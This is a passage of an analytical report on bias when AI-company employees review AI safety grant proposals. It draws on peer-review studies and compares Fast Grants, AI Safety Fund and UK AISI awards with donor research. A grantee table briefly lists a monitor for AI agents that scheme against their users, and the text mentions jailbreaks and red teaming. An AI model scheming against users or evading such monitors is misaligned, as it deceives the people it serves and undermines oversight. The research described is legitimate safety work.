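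Officials can also overrule reviewers after a grant has begun. The Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting group set up under Trump, helped initiate grant terminations across NSF, and the White House flagged awards to cut, according to federal records described in FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026).

Peer review may also change. In July 2026 the White House told agencies to experiment with other ways of assessing proposals, and its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, pointed to the "golden ticket" system that a Danish foundation has tried, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Trump officials plan to shift more research funding to individual scientists*. A golden ticket lets one reviewer back a proposal that the rest of the panel would have turned down. This could help unusual ideas, but it would also make an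 undeclared conflict more serious, because a single reviewer could win a friend a grant without persuading anyone else.

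## Do expert reviewers favour proposals that resemble their own work?

The evidence is mixed. At the NIH, reviewers gave a small advantage to applicants whose work they had cited, but they were also better at identifying the strongest of those applicants. In a blind experiment at a US medical school, reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own research. Both studies are about medical scientists judging other medical scientists, so the findings only partly apply to AI company employees.

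Conflict-of-interest rules barely address intellectual closeness, which is how much a proposal's topic and methods resemble the reviewer's own research. Funders usually want this closeness because they look for reviewers who know the subject.

### Why a funder might want company staff

A developer's employees know things about new models that outsiders learn months later or never. Suppose a university team asks for $400,000 to write a difficult test of hacking skills. A reviewer from a developer may know that her company's unreleased model already passes most questions of that kind, so the test would be too easy by the time the team published it. A professor on the panel could not know this.

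A company employee may know which ideas have already failed, since companies have little reason to publish experiments that didn't work. She probably also has a better sense of cost than an academic reviewer. A professor might reject a plan to retrain a small model forty times as too expensive, while an engineer who does this every month knows that it would cost less than the team's salaries.

Some safety methods work in a paper but never reach a product, for example because they double the cost of every answer. An employee who has tried to persuade a product team to adopt such a method can judge whether a proposed one would also fail to reach a product. UK AISI asks roughly this under "actionability".

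Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024) explain in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* why such knowledge is hard to replace. Suppose applicants claim that their method is the best available for a problem. A reviewer who doesn't understand the method has to take their word for it. One who understands the method but not the field can judge whether the plan would work, but not whether someone else is trying something better. Only a reviewer who understands both can judge the claim.

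Employers' confidentiality rules may stop company reviewers from giving their reasons. The reviewer in the hacking example can't tell the panel about an unreleased model, so she can only say that the test will be too easy, and the panel has to decide whether to trust her.

### Why closeness might bias a reviewer

In a guide for scientists, one NIH reviewer described how a specialist might think in a panel meeting: "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science." A specialist can believe this honestly, because most people choose a specialty they think matters and find more reasons to think so over the years.

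In 1991, the sociologists Travis and Collins described "cognitive cronyism", a preference for one's own school of thought that doesn't depend on personal friendship. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) also cites them for the danger that reviewers may protect an orthodox theory by being harsh on nearby work that contradicts it. A reviewer may also mark down a rival who could take money or attention from her own lab.

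A researcher at an AI company might favour a proposal that extends her team's interpretability method and resist one that would make the method obsolete, though both are close to her work. If she added a point to the first and took a point off the second, her average score for close proposals would stay the same and show no bias.

### Separating knowledge from favouritism

If a reviewer approves more proposals in her own area, she may be biased, or she may know which ones are good. In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), the economist Danielle Li found a way to tell the two apart in NIH data. She starts from a simple model of a committee taking advice from one reviewer.

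The committee wants to fund an application only if its expected quality is above some cutoff, U. The reviewer wants the same for applications unrelated to her own work, but she gets a private benefit, B, if a related one is funded. She therefore recommends a related application whenever she expects its quality to be above U − B. If the cutoff is 7 out of 10 and her private benefit is worth half a point, she will recommend related applications that she rates above 6.5.

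The committee can't verify her advice. It should still listen while B is small, because she judges related applications more accurately than any other member. Once B is large enough, her recommendation contains so little information that the committee should ignore it. This is a fair description of the panel's position when it hears from the employee who can't explain why the hacking test is too easy.

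In the model, reviewers' bias raises a related applicant's chance of funding at every level of quality. Reviewers' knowledge makes funding depend more on quality, so strong related applicants gain and weak ones lose.

Li looked for both traces in 93,558 applications for the R01, the NIH's main research grant, from 1992 to 2005. She counted an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. She then compared applicants in the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent committee members. Permanent members serve four-year terms and have more influence than temporary members, whose publication records are similar. She held the total number of citing reviewers equal because good scientists get more citations.

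Li also needed to measure the quality of rejected applications. R01 applicants have usually done so much preliminary work that they publish it even if they don't get the grant, so she matched application titles to papers the applicants published within about a year of the review and counted the citations those papers later received.

Each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant was associated with a 3.3 percentage point higher chance of funding before adjustment. When Li compared similar applications, the difference fell to 0.7 points, against an average success rate of 21.4 per cent. Most of the apparent favouritism arose because reviewers had cited better scientists. A raw count of ties between an AI company and its grantees would probably exaggerate favouritism in the same way.

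Li attributed about 0.5 points of the remaining advantage to bias, which helped an applicant about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation of extra quality would have. But the link between quality and funding was over 50 per cent stronger for applicants who were related to a permanent member. Li estimated that if committees had treated these applicants as unrelated, about 2,500 decisions would have changed and the funded projects would have produced 2 to 3 per cent fewer publications and citations.

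Li (2017) repeats the conclusion a little more cautiously in the journal version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, writing that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss from excluding closely linked reviewers at around 3 per cent.

This benefit is small. If it carried over to a $10 million program such as OpenAI's Fast Grants, excluding close reviewers would cost the equivalent of $200,000 to $300,000, or roughly one of the fifty grants. A funder might well accept that cost for a process that outsiders trust. In the journal's summary, Li worries that a field that looks like a club will put off newcomers, a loss that her citation counts don't measure.

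Citations are also a weak measure when researchers in a fashionable area all cite one another, because a reviewer who favours the area will seem to have chosen well. Li acknowledges that this would lead her to underestimate bias.

The choice of committee mattered more than the closeness of its members. In the 2013 draft, a proposal one standard deviation better than another had a 6.3 per cent higher chance of funding at the median committee and a 13.3 per cent higher chance at the 75th-percentile committee. In the worst quarter to third of committees, better proposals were less likely to win.

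### Harsher on their own ground

Boudreau and colleagues found the opposite in an experiment that gives stronger evidence about cause. They worked with a US medical school that was about to award seed grants for endocrine disease research. The school's open call drew 150 short proposals, each by a single author. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's scientists, only some of whom had published on endocrine disease, and randomly assigned each of them 15 proposals. The evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

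The evaluators scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely impact. The researchers measured intellectual distance by comparing the subject keywords librarians had assigned to an evaluator's papers with the proposal's keywords. Evaluators from outside the disease area scored proposals 0.37 points higher than evaluators inside it did. The gap between the closest and most distant pairings was about 1.1 points, or 0.86 in the strictest analysis.

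The researchers think that experts notice more faults. Any scientist can see the promise of a new idea, but only someone who has tried something similar will notice a problem with one of its experiments. They looked for signs of self-interest and found none. Scores didn't drop suddenly for the closest proposals, where rivalry should be strongest, and proposals that were both close and highly novel got no extra penalty.

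Ranking the proposals by their closest evaluators alone moved them by an average of 32 places out of 150. Some of that movement must be noise, since a ranking based on fewer scores is less stable. But after the researchers removed part of the noise, the experts and the wider group disagreed even more about the best proposals, which suggests that the experts were seeing real differences.

The second finding, that evaluators gave low scores to very novel proposals, matters more to a company that pays outsiders for ideas it wouldn't have had. The researchers measured novelty by counting the pairs of keywords in a proposal that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals did badly. The penalty was about the same whether the evaluator's own research was close to the proposal or distant from it. Boudreau and colleagues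 can't rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average. If they aren't, a panel that follows its scores will underfund them whether its members come from OpenAI or a university.

### How both results can be true

The two studies measure closeness differently, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Li's reviewers had cited the applicant, which usually means they found the work useful. Boudreau's evaluators only shared a subject with the proposal, and a scientist can think poorly of other work on her subject.

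The NIH reviewers also knew the applicants' names and discussed the strongest applications together, which gave them a chance to argue for particular applicants. The medical school's evaluators worked alone, without knowing who the applicants were. The stakes were also lower in the experiment. Its top 12 proposals each won $2,500 and a better chance at a later $1 million pot, while an average R01 was worth $1.7 million.

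Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, discuss the finding that reviewers score proposals more harshly when the topic is closer to their own expertise. They report that the seniority of reviewer and applicant could alter this link, and suggest that social networks may subtly affect scoring. For example, a young reviewer may find it harder to criticise a famous applicant.

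Franzoni and colleagues come closest to reconciling the results. They studied 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder of science in Denmark, made between 2012 and 2018. They used language models to compare each proposal with the reviewer's earlier publications, and followed the funded projects for at least five years.

High scores from experts in a proposal's subject predicted success after funding, while scores from other reviewers did not. Yet the experts made larger errors than the other reviewers on average, almost entirely because proposals they gave top scores often disappointed. Their bad scores were usually right.

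So an expert can be stricter than her colleagues overall and still overrate a few favourites. The authors tested whether experts were taking risks on novel ideas, which would also produce disappointing results, and found no sign of it. They suggest, but did not test, that experts may exaggerate the importance of their own area or promote it strategically.

Their evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised experiment. The foundation chose reviewers partly for their expertise, and the researchers could see results only for funded proposals. They corrected for this statistically, using each reviewer's workload, but the correction depends on assumptions that nobody can fully check.

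Franzoni and colleagues also found that reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence over funding decisions but were no better at predicting success. AI safety panels may give similar weight to the opinions of reviewers who work at famous companies.

### When the reviewer knows the applicant

Personal ties seem to pose a greater risk than shared interests. *Connections and Scientific Grants* (Hu and Huang, 2022) examines the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), which received about 230,000 applications in 2019. The paper counts a researcher as connected to a panel member if the two had worked on an NSFC grant together.

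Connected researchers won more than twice as many grants in years when their contact sat on a review committee. The effect was much smaller in other years, and almost disappeared when the contact sat on a committee for a different field or type of grant. If connected researchers won more because they were more talented, they should do well every year, so the timing points to favouritism. After winning, connected researchers also published 9 per cent fewer papers as first author than unconnected winners, and those papers received 15 per cent fewer citations.

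This is the reverse of what Li found in the US, where applicants with ties to reviewers did better research than the people who would have replaced them. The NIH excludes co-authors, advisers and colleagues as reviewers, so the ties that remained in Li's data were mostly intellectual. Hu and Huang measured the kind of tie that the NIH tries to exclude. They also argue that the exchange of favours is particularly important in Chinese society, so a doubling may be too high an estimate for other countries.

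Older evidence comes from two Swedish studies. Wennerås and Wold (1997) studied postdoctoral fellowships with a sample of 55 reviewers, and Sandström and Hällsten (2008) studied 280 grant applications. Hu and Huang class both as descriptive evidence of nepotism from small samples, meaning that they show a pattern but don't establish that reviewers' ties to applicants caused it.

AI safety is a small field, so intellectual and personal ties will often overlap. A reviewer who has cited an applicant may also have worked with them at a previous company. A recusal rule can cover their shared employment but usually won't cover the citation.

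### How much one reviewer can change

The scores from the medical school allow a rough estimate of how reviewers' bias affects a panel. Differences between proposals explained 26 per cent of the variation in scores, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. After the researchers allowed for each proposal's quality and each evaluator's general harshness, the remaining disagreement had a standard deviation of 1.7 points.

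Suppose every panel member scores every proposal independently, the funder averages the scores and pays for the top tenth, and the averages follow a bell curve. One reviewer adds a point to a proposal because it resembles her own work.

On a panel of three, her extra point raises the proposal's average by a third of a point. Panel averages would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points (the square root of 1.3² + 1.7²/3), so the proposal moves up by 0.2 standard deviations. It can then reach the top tenth if it would otherwise have scored 1.08 standard deviations above the mean, instead of the usual 1.28, so its chance of funding rises from 10 to 14 per cent. On a panel of eight, the extra point adds an eighth of a point to the average and raises the chance to about 12 per cent.

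| Chance of funding for a proposal that would otherwise have 10% | One reader | Panel of three | Panel of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer adds a point | 21% | 14% | 12% |
| One reviewer takes off a point | 4% | 7% | 9% |
| Every reviewer adds a point | 21% | 25% | 28% |

The effect is larger for a proposal whose true quality is exactly at the funding line. One extra point from a friendly reviewer raises its chance of funding from 50 to 63 per cent on a panel of three, and to 58 per cent on a panel of eight.

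The effect of a reviewer's consistent preference also accumulates over a whole funding round. Suppose 1,000 proposals compete for 100 grants, half of them use a method that one reviewer likes, and the two halves are equal in quality. If she gives an extra point to every proposal that uses her method, a panel of three will fund about 59 of them and 41 of the others. A panel of eight will fund about 54 and 46, a split that would not look odd to an outsider.

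Reviewers' preference for proposals like their own work has a larger proportional effect when a smaller share of proposals is funded. At the 2 per cent success rate of OpenAI's Fast Grants, one extra point from a sympathetic reviewer on a panel of three raises a proposal's chance of funding to 3.2 per cent. That is a 60 per cent increase, compared with 40 per cent at a higher success rate.

The first column of the table matters most for early screening. If a single employee reads each short application and advances one in ten to a panel, her preferences can double an applicant's chance of reaching the panel or cut it by more than half. Fast Grants may have worked roughly this way, though OpenAI has not disclosed how it screened applications.

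When reviewers share a preference, a larger panel gives that preference slightly more influence (last row of the table), because averaging removes the members' random disagreements and leaves what they have in common. Eight people from one company's research team may well share a view of which methods are promising. Replacing one of them with an outsider would do more good than adding a ninth colleague.

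The calculation also ignores discussion among panel members. At the NIH, up to three members assess an application before the meeting. They can have it rejected without discussion, and in many committees anyone who votes outside the range of their scores must give a reason. A thirty-person NIH committee can therefore behave more like a panel of three. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues tested how much reviewers influence one another in a field experiment with 247 faculty members at seven US medical schools. They found that some reviewers were more easily swayed than others, in ways that could bias a committee's decisions.

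Bias probably does most damage near the funding line, because panels are least certain about quality there. In *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015), an NIH score one standard deviation better predicted 16 per cent more citations and 8 per cent more publications among otherwise similar applicants, according to slides published by COSSA (2015), an association of social science organisations. Franzoni and colleagues reviewed that paper and a later re-analysis of it, and concluded that NIH rankings predict outcomes well at the top but only weakly near the cutoff. Li's results also suggest that reviewers act on their bias more when it could decide the outcome, since relatedness had a larger effect on whether an applicant won than on the score.

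### From academic reviewers to company employees

These studies contain very little about reviewers from industry. Hu and Huang found network records for 8,497 of the 9,023 panel members they identified, and most of the missing ones worked in industry or abroad. The usual measures of expertise would also work poorly for company employees. Li used citations, and the other two teams compared proposals with reviewers' published papers. An engineer who had spent five years testing unreleased models for a company that published none of the work would appear to have little expertise in all three studies.

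The benefit of expertise probably carries over to company reviewers. It would be surprising if people who train large models were worse than the average computer scientist at judging a proposal about training them. The preference for familiar work probably carries over too, since there is no reason to think company employees are less prone to it than other reviewers.

Li's reviewers mostly stood to gain from the growth of a research area. A neurotoxicologist who favours neurotoxicology, for example, also helps her competitors at other universities. A company employee who favours her team's method, however, may be helping one firm, and she also has an interest in the result when a proposal would test that firm's products. The estimates of bias in medicine are therefore a poor guide to how an employee would treat a study that might embarrass her employer, and I would treat them as a minimum.

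Citations are also a worse measure of success in AI safety. A good test of whether a model helps people make a biological weapon may get few citations because the most useful parts have to stay secret. A funder that wanted such tests would therefore learn little from finding that company reviewers are excellent at choosing widely cited papers.

The strongest objection to excluding company staff is that there may be nobody to replace them. The NIH could exclude closely linked reviewers and lose only 2 to 3 per cent of the quality of the research it funded, because the rest of the committee were still good biologists. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the scores of reviewers without specific expertise did not predict success. An AI safety fund that replaced its only experts with clever generalists could end up much closer to the Novo Nordisk result.

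The case for using company reviewers despite this bias depends on the subject. Plenty of academics can judge a proposal in learning theory, or an interpretability project on a small model that anyone can download, so company reviewers add little there and are just as biased. Far fewer outsiders know how the newest models behave under attack. Former employees and the staff of bodies such as UK AISI have some of this knowledge, though former employees' knowledge goes out of date quickly.

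Franzoni and colleagues found experts' criticism more reliable than their praise, and a funder that uses company reviewers could apply this finding. If an employee says that an experiment has already failed, the panel should probably believe her, but if she praises a proposal highly, it should get a second opinion. This advice reverses when the proposal would test her employer's model or challenge its methods, because her objections would then serve her own interests and her praise would be unusually convincing.

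## Do the funded projects match the donor companies' own methods?

The few known winners of OpenAI's Fast Grants seem to use methods similar to the company's own. The AI Safety Fund's projects mostly study the same subjects as the donors and often use the same methods, while the Alignment Project's awards range more widely. The calls for proposals explain much of how closely the projects match, so a close match is weak evidence that company reviewers favoured familiar work.

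### What a match would look like

A project can resemble a donor's research in topic, method or both. For example, a developer might test its own models for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. A university team that writes a harder test of the same kind matches the developer in both, while an economist who studies how insurers would price the risk matches it only in topic. A shared method is better evidence of a reviewer's preferences, because nearly everyone in the field worries about biological weapons and far fewer people write tests.

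To suggest that reviewers influenced the match, the share of grants using the donor's methods also has to exceed the share of applications using them. If both shares are 60 per cent, the selection didn't increase the resemblance. If the share rises from 30 per cent of applications to 60 per cent of grants, the reviewers either favoured familiar work or found that the familiar proposals were better.

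A full comparison would cover the donor's own research, the call for proposals, the applications and the awards. The applications are unpublished, so outsiders can compare only the other three.

### What developers' safety teams publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used one of OpenAI's models to categorize 1,178 safety and reliability papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five AI companies and six American universities. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on alignment, meaning changes to a model's training after its initial training run, and on testing and evaluation, both of which happen before customers use the model. The companies studied bias less and less, until only the universities were studying it.

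The companies also published little about what happens after release. Only 4 per cent of their papers dealt with subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or legal liability. The universities' share was only slightly higher, at 6 per cent. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which helped fund the study, also gave money to the AI Safety Fund.

Delaney and Guest (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on safe AI development into nine approaches. They looked for areas that the companies had neglected and had little incentive to take up. The companies had published very little on multi-agent safety, the study of what goes wrong when AI systems interact with one another.

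Published papers are an incomplete guide to a company's methods. The blog analysis *How much of AI labs' research is safety* counted 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind. It used a Google model to guess from each title whether the work was about safety. The share classed as safety fell at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI. But a commenter pointed out that the count had missed a separate site where Anthropic puts much of its safety writing. Another commenter argued that nobody could measure the companies' real priorities without private data.

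A grant for a method that a company uses internally but has never published will look like a new idea, so the baseline misses some matches. It is more reliable for showing which approaches the companies favour in public.

### Fast Grants and the weak-to-strong paper

The first direction in OpenAI's call, weak-to-strong generalization, was also the subject of the Superalignment team's first paper.

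Collin Burns, the first author, explained the experiment in a talk on 9 December 2023, also called *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The team trained a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, on correct answers to a language task, and it scored a little over 60 per cent. They then trained GPT-4 on the small model's answers, including its mistakes. GPT-4 scored clearly higher than the small model, but lower than when it was trained on correct answers. The same thing happened across 22 tasks.

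The team then trained GPT-4 to make confident predictions even where they differed from the teacher's. With this change, a teacher that was right about 60 per cent of the time could produce a student that was right more than 80 per cent of the time. The method still failed in some settings, including the training of reward models, which score a chatbot's answers and matter more for alignment.

Burns asked the audience to work on three open problems: building experiments that more closely resemble a future in which people supervise smarter machines, finding better training methods, and explaining when and why the methods work. He said the research needed little computing power and no background in alignment.

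He also told them that OpenAI would give more than $2 million in prizes for the best work on the paper over the next year, and another $7 million in grants for this and other areas of superalignment. According to a note on the transcript, OpenAI later cancelled the prizes and moved the money into Fast Grants. About a fifth of the $10 million program was therefore first meant to reward work building on one paper by the team that ran it. OpenAI may have spread the money over other topics afterwards, but the prize offer, made before anyone had applied, is strong evidence that the call followed the team's own research.

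The other directions in the call also resembled OpenAI's own research. According to the speaker notes for an OpenAI forum event on *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns was interested in making models honest without human supervision, which is close to the "AI lie detector" in the call. His co-author Pavel Izmailov worked on interpretability. On scalable oversight, OpenAI researchers later published *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), about using models to find mistakes in other models' output. They thanked Leike and Sutskever for their "vision of superalignment". Someone who was apparently on the team, commenting on the LessWrong post *Introducing Superalignment*, described its plan as scalable oversight, easy-to-hard generalization, interpretability, and adversarial training and testing.

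#### The grantees who can be identified

Only a few of the fifty grantees have said publicly what the money was for. Some did so in university announcements, such as the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago's *Research Highlight* and the University of Virginia's *UVA Professor Receives OpenAI Grant*. Others thanked OpenAI in their papers, including *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) and *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024).

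A sixth award probably belongs with them. Washington University in St. Louis' *OpenAI awards grant to improve machine learning models* reports that Chien-Ju Ho received $133,000 to study how weak human supervision might improve strong models. He compares the problem to chess, where a weak player may learn more from a slightly better one than from a world champion. The university does not name the program, but the amount and subject are consistent with it.

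| Recipient | Research | Closest direction in OpenAI's call |
|---|---|---|
| Zhiyuan Li (TTIC) and Sanjeev Arora (Princeton) | Theory of weak-to-strong generalization, and new algorithms for it | Weak-to-strong generalization |
| *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Theory of the same effect | Weak-to-strong generalization |
| *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* | Alignment of models on tasks too hard for people to supervise | Weak-to-strong generalization |
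| Yu Meng (Virginia) | Learning from incomplete or inconsistent labels | Weak-to-strong generalization |
| Chien-Ju Ho (Washington University), probable | Weak human supervision of strong models | Weak-to-strong generalization |
| Philip Torr's group (Oxford) | Interpretability of language models | Interpretability |

Five of the six projects fit the team's main topic, and at least three of them took up problems on Burns's list. Li, for example, planned to work out the theory behind OpenAI's result and design better algorithms.

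This sample is badly skewed, though, because one of the easiest ways to find grantees is to search for papers that mention weak-to-strong generalization, which misses anyone who used the money for something else. The six awards are also only 12 per cent of the total. An outsider can say only that OpenAI awarded about a tenth of its grants, and possibly a much larger share, to work on its own team's topic.

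Some of these researchers might have done similar work without OpenAI. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) explains that several older fields, including semi-supervised learning and self-training, build on the idea that a model can outperform the labels it learns from. The term "weak-to-strong generalization" was new in December 2023, but many people already had the skills. A reviewer who chose one of them may have been rewarding long experience with the problem.

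### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) organises its own work into four workstreams, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*. They cover AI and biology, AI and cybersecurity, the security of the models themselves, and the written frameworks that companies use to manage severe risks.

Two of Meridian's three calls, on biosecurity and cybersecurity, closely follow this list. In December 2024, a month after Meridian released the biosecurity call, the Forum published its own taxonomy of biological safety evaluations. The third call, on AI agents and the authentication of AI-generated media, matches no Forum workstream, so the Forum's agenda doesn't explain all of Meridian's topics.

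Some of the suggested projects also resembled the companies' own work. In its biosecurity call, Meridian Prime asked for benchmarks and for uplift studies, which compare people working with and without AI. It referred applicants to an OpenAI study of whether language models help people create biological threats. In its cybersecurity call, Meridian Prime also asked for uplift studies, along with tests of whether models can find and exploit software weaknesses. Its more unusual suggestions included forecasting how AI will affect cyber attacks and working with psychologists to test models' skill at phishing.

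#### The reading lists

The biosecurity and agent calls listed relevant literature, but the cybersecurity call did not. Five of the 16 entries across the two lists are by donor companies. The biosecurity call lists one each from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the agent call, Meridian Prime listed one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It gave only the authors' names for the Microsoft paper, which is about AutoGen, a system for building applications from several cooperating models. Neither list includes an entry by Google.

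Anthropic's entry in both calls is the same paper, on scalable oversight. Donor companies led 31 per cent of the works in the reading if that paper is counted twice, and 27 per cent (four of 15) if it is counted once. The count would probably rise if it included every paper with a co-author from a donor company.

Someone listing the best-known papers without any thought of the donors might well have included four or five of the companies' papers. In the sample that Strauss and colleagues studied, companies published 383 of the 1,178 safety papers, or 33 per cent. Their share of all safety research must be lower, because the sample leaves out think tanks such as RAND, which is on the biosecurity list, and most of the world's universities. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each get far more citations for this work than any university in the sample.

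In its list, Meridian put the scalable oversight paper under a heading about whether models can help people hide the making of biological weapons, a subject the paper has little to do with. Whoever drafted the list may have known the donors' papers well or been in a hurry. Either way, the list may have affected proposals, because the criteria told applicants to cover existing research, and applicants would naturally start with the papers the funder had named.

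#### The frontier-model rule

Because the calls were largely limited to frontier models, most projects were bound to study the kind of product the donors make. The limit also excluded much academic work that uses small models for their low cost and ease of inspection.

This isn't necessarily self-serving, since a fund that exists to find dangers in the newest models should probably pay people to study them. The evaluators could therefore hardly have chosen anything else, so a portfolio full of research on frontier models is no evidence of their preferences.

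#### The eleven projects

The Frontier Model Forum published the title of each second-round project, which is enough for a rough classification.

| Grantee | Topic | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Agents that scheme against their users | Monitor that works without access to the model's internals |
| California Institute of Technology | Biosecurity | AI tool to detect dangerous proteins that mimic others |
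| Institute for Decentralized AI | Networks of many agents | Oversight system |
| Faculty AI | Biosecurity | Automated red teaming |
| FAR.AI | Language models and adversaries | Measurement of a safety gap |
| FutureHouse | Biology, AI-designed experiments | Benchmark |
| Morgan State University | Cybersecurity | Comparison of people with and without AI tools |
| Nemesys Insights | Cybersecurity, probably of industrial control systems | Benchmark and uplift study |
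| SecureBio | Agents that could help to cause large-scale harm | Capability evaluation |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity, agents that operate computers | Capability evaluation |
| University of Toronto | Groups of language models | Study of how sanctions regulate behaviour |

Seven of the eleven projects mainly measure what models can do or how they fail: those of Faculty AI, FAR.AI, FutureHouse, Morgan State, Nemesys, SecureBio and Illinois. Strauss and colleagues found that testing and evaluation was one of two areas where company research concentrated, so these projects match company research in method as well as topic.

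None of the listed projects obviously copies a particular company's technique, whereas some Fast Grants projects extended OpenAI's paper. Tests of dangerous capabilities are also fairly generic, and a government or an insurer would want much the same ones.

The projects by the Institute for Decentralized AI and the University of Toronto are exceptions. Both study interactions among many AI systems, the area in which Delaney and Guest had found very little company research. The Toronto project, on how groups of models punish one another, seems closer to political science than to a developer's usual safety work. Whoever made the awards was willing to fund at least some work outside the companies' usual methods.

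No funded project's title mentions authenticating AI-generated media, although Meridian had asked for research on it, and none mentions phishing or forecasting. The evaluators may have disliked these subjects, or they may not have received any good proposals about them.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI says its 60 awards cover mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, among other fields. It described three of the awards in detail, including LawZero's Scientist AI.

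In another project, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study the incentives around AI systems. They model how a system adapts to a user's preferences over time and the drawbacks of this adaptation. People can't choose to forget, but a designer can decide what an AI system remembers, and the team is also studying whether this could be used to shape the system's behaviour.

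The third project, by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, is about optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Today's optimisers produce good models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The Stanford method follows a known probability distribution, which could make the outcome easier to predict and perhaps to steer. The team plans to test it at a meaningful scale.

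Neither project looks much like the alignment and testing work the companies usually publish. But UK AISI chose these examples to show the range of its portfolio, so the typical award may be more conventional.

The UK AI Security Institute and the AI Safety Fund (AISF) differed first in their calls for proposals. The institute arranged its research questions by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and told applicants to go straight to their own field, such as economics. The AISF's agent call required a project on deployed frontier models that would finish within a year, which would have ruled out much of this research before anyone judged it.

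Even the British institute suggested that applicants take ideas from three outside lists of research problems, two from the developers Google DeepMind and Anthropic and one from Redwood Research. Anthropic was a donor to the fund, but applicants were free to ignore its list.

Anthropic backed both funds from the start, and Microsoft and OpenAI also paid into both, although they joined the British fund late. If donors' preferences determined what a program funded, the two portfolios should be more alike than they are. The difference suggests that the body that writes the call for proposals affects the portfolio more than the companies that pay. But companies can also write the call, as OpenAI did for Fast Grants, and the AISF's donors chose its main subject.

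### Four explanations for a match

Apart from the call for proposals itself, a match could arise for any or all of four reasons: the topics were urgent, applicants tailored their proposals to the donor, the whole field shares one agenda, or reviewers leaned towards familiar work.

#### Urgency and a shared agenda

Other funders' choices can help show whether the topics were popular anyway. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, runs a program with $12 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy. The program's page, *Grantmaking*, lists four projects. One uses weak-to-strong generalization to explain the decisions of AI systems that play chess or Go better than people do. The others are about red teaming, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and several kinds of robustness. All four would have fitted OpenAI's list of directions.

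FAR.AI isn't entirely independent of the companies, though. It hosted the transcript of Burns's talk, the AISF later gave it a grant, and it considered only researchers nominated by established experts. Its choices show that the topics were popular in the same community, but not necessarily that they were the most urgent.

The mix of subjects in safety research as a whole has also changed. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that interpretability and related work fell from 55.9 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 per cent in 2025, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18 to 60 per cent. Agent foundations, the most theoretical group, fell from 17.6 to 0.6 per cent. The early percentages are probably unstable because they are based on so few papers.

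The AISF's preference for testing and attacking models over theory therefore fits the general trend, but its emphasis on biology and cybersecurity doesn't. Tests of these dangers are still a small part of what the main machine learning conferences publish, so the emphasis more likely came from the donors, who had chosen dangerous capabilities as the fund's main subject.

Companies may also have partly shaped the shared agenda. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) used the acknowledgements in papers at leading AI conferences to identify their funding, and found that the share with industry funding rose from 0.6 per cent in 1998 to 9 per cent in 2022. It also found that these papers were more insular in what they cite. If companies set the agenda through their papers and academics follow it, a donor's grants will match its research even when nobody on the panel has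 ever worked for a company.

When funded projects match a donor company's own methods, outsiders can't really tell whether the cause is urgency or a shared agenda. Researchers tend to work on what they think is urgent, and they learn what is urgent partly from one another.

#### Tailored proposals

Applicants to Fast Grants had just over nine weeks between the call and the deadline, and by the deadline weak-to-strong generalization had been a named research direction for only about as long. Anyone who proposed to work on it had either thought of the project in those weeks or renamed an older one. Some applicants therefore almost certainly tailored their proposals to the call, as Burns had openly invited them to do.

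Some of the work was clearly under way before OpenAI chose its grantees. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* appeared in March 2024, the month in which OpenAI had promised its decisions, and TTIC dates Li and Arora's award to April, so most of the research must have been done without the grant. In this case OpenAI probably found people who already shared its interests rather than paying them to change direction. The result would be the same if its reviewers had looked for work they recognised.

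#### Leaning reviewers

Even if the Forum published all applications to the AISF, comparing them with the awards might not show whether the evaluators preferred familiar work.

If 40 per cent of the fund's applications were about testing and measurement, evaluators with no preference among topics would still have about a one in ten chance of picking at least seven such projects out of eleven. A real preference of this size could therefore easily be mistaken for luck.

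The answer would be much clearer for Fast Grants if OpenAI published just the topic of each application, without names or scores. If weak-to-strong projects made up 40 per cent of applications and 64 per cent of the fifty grants, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. The reviewers could still reply that the weak-to-strong proposals were the best ones, and checking that would require the scores or several years of results.

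## What happened when other industries funded research on their own products?

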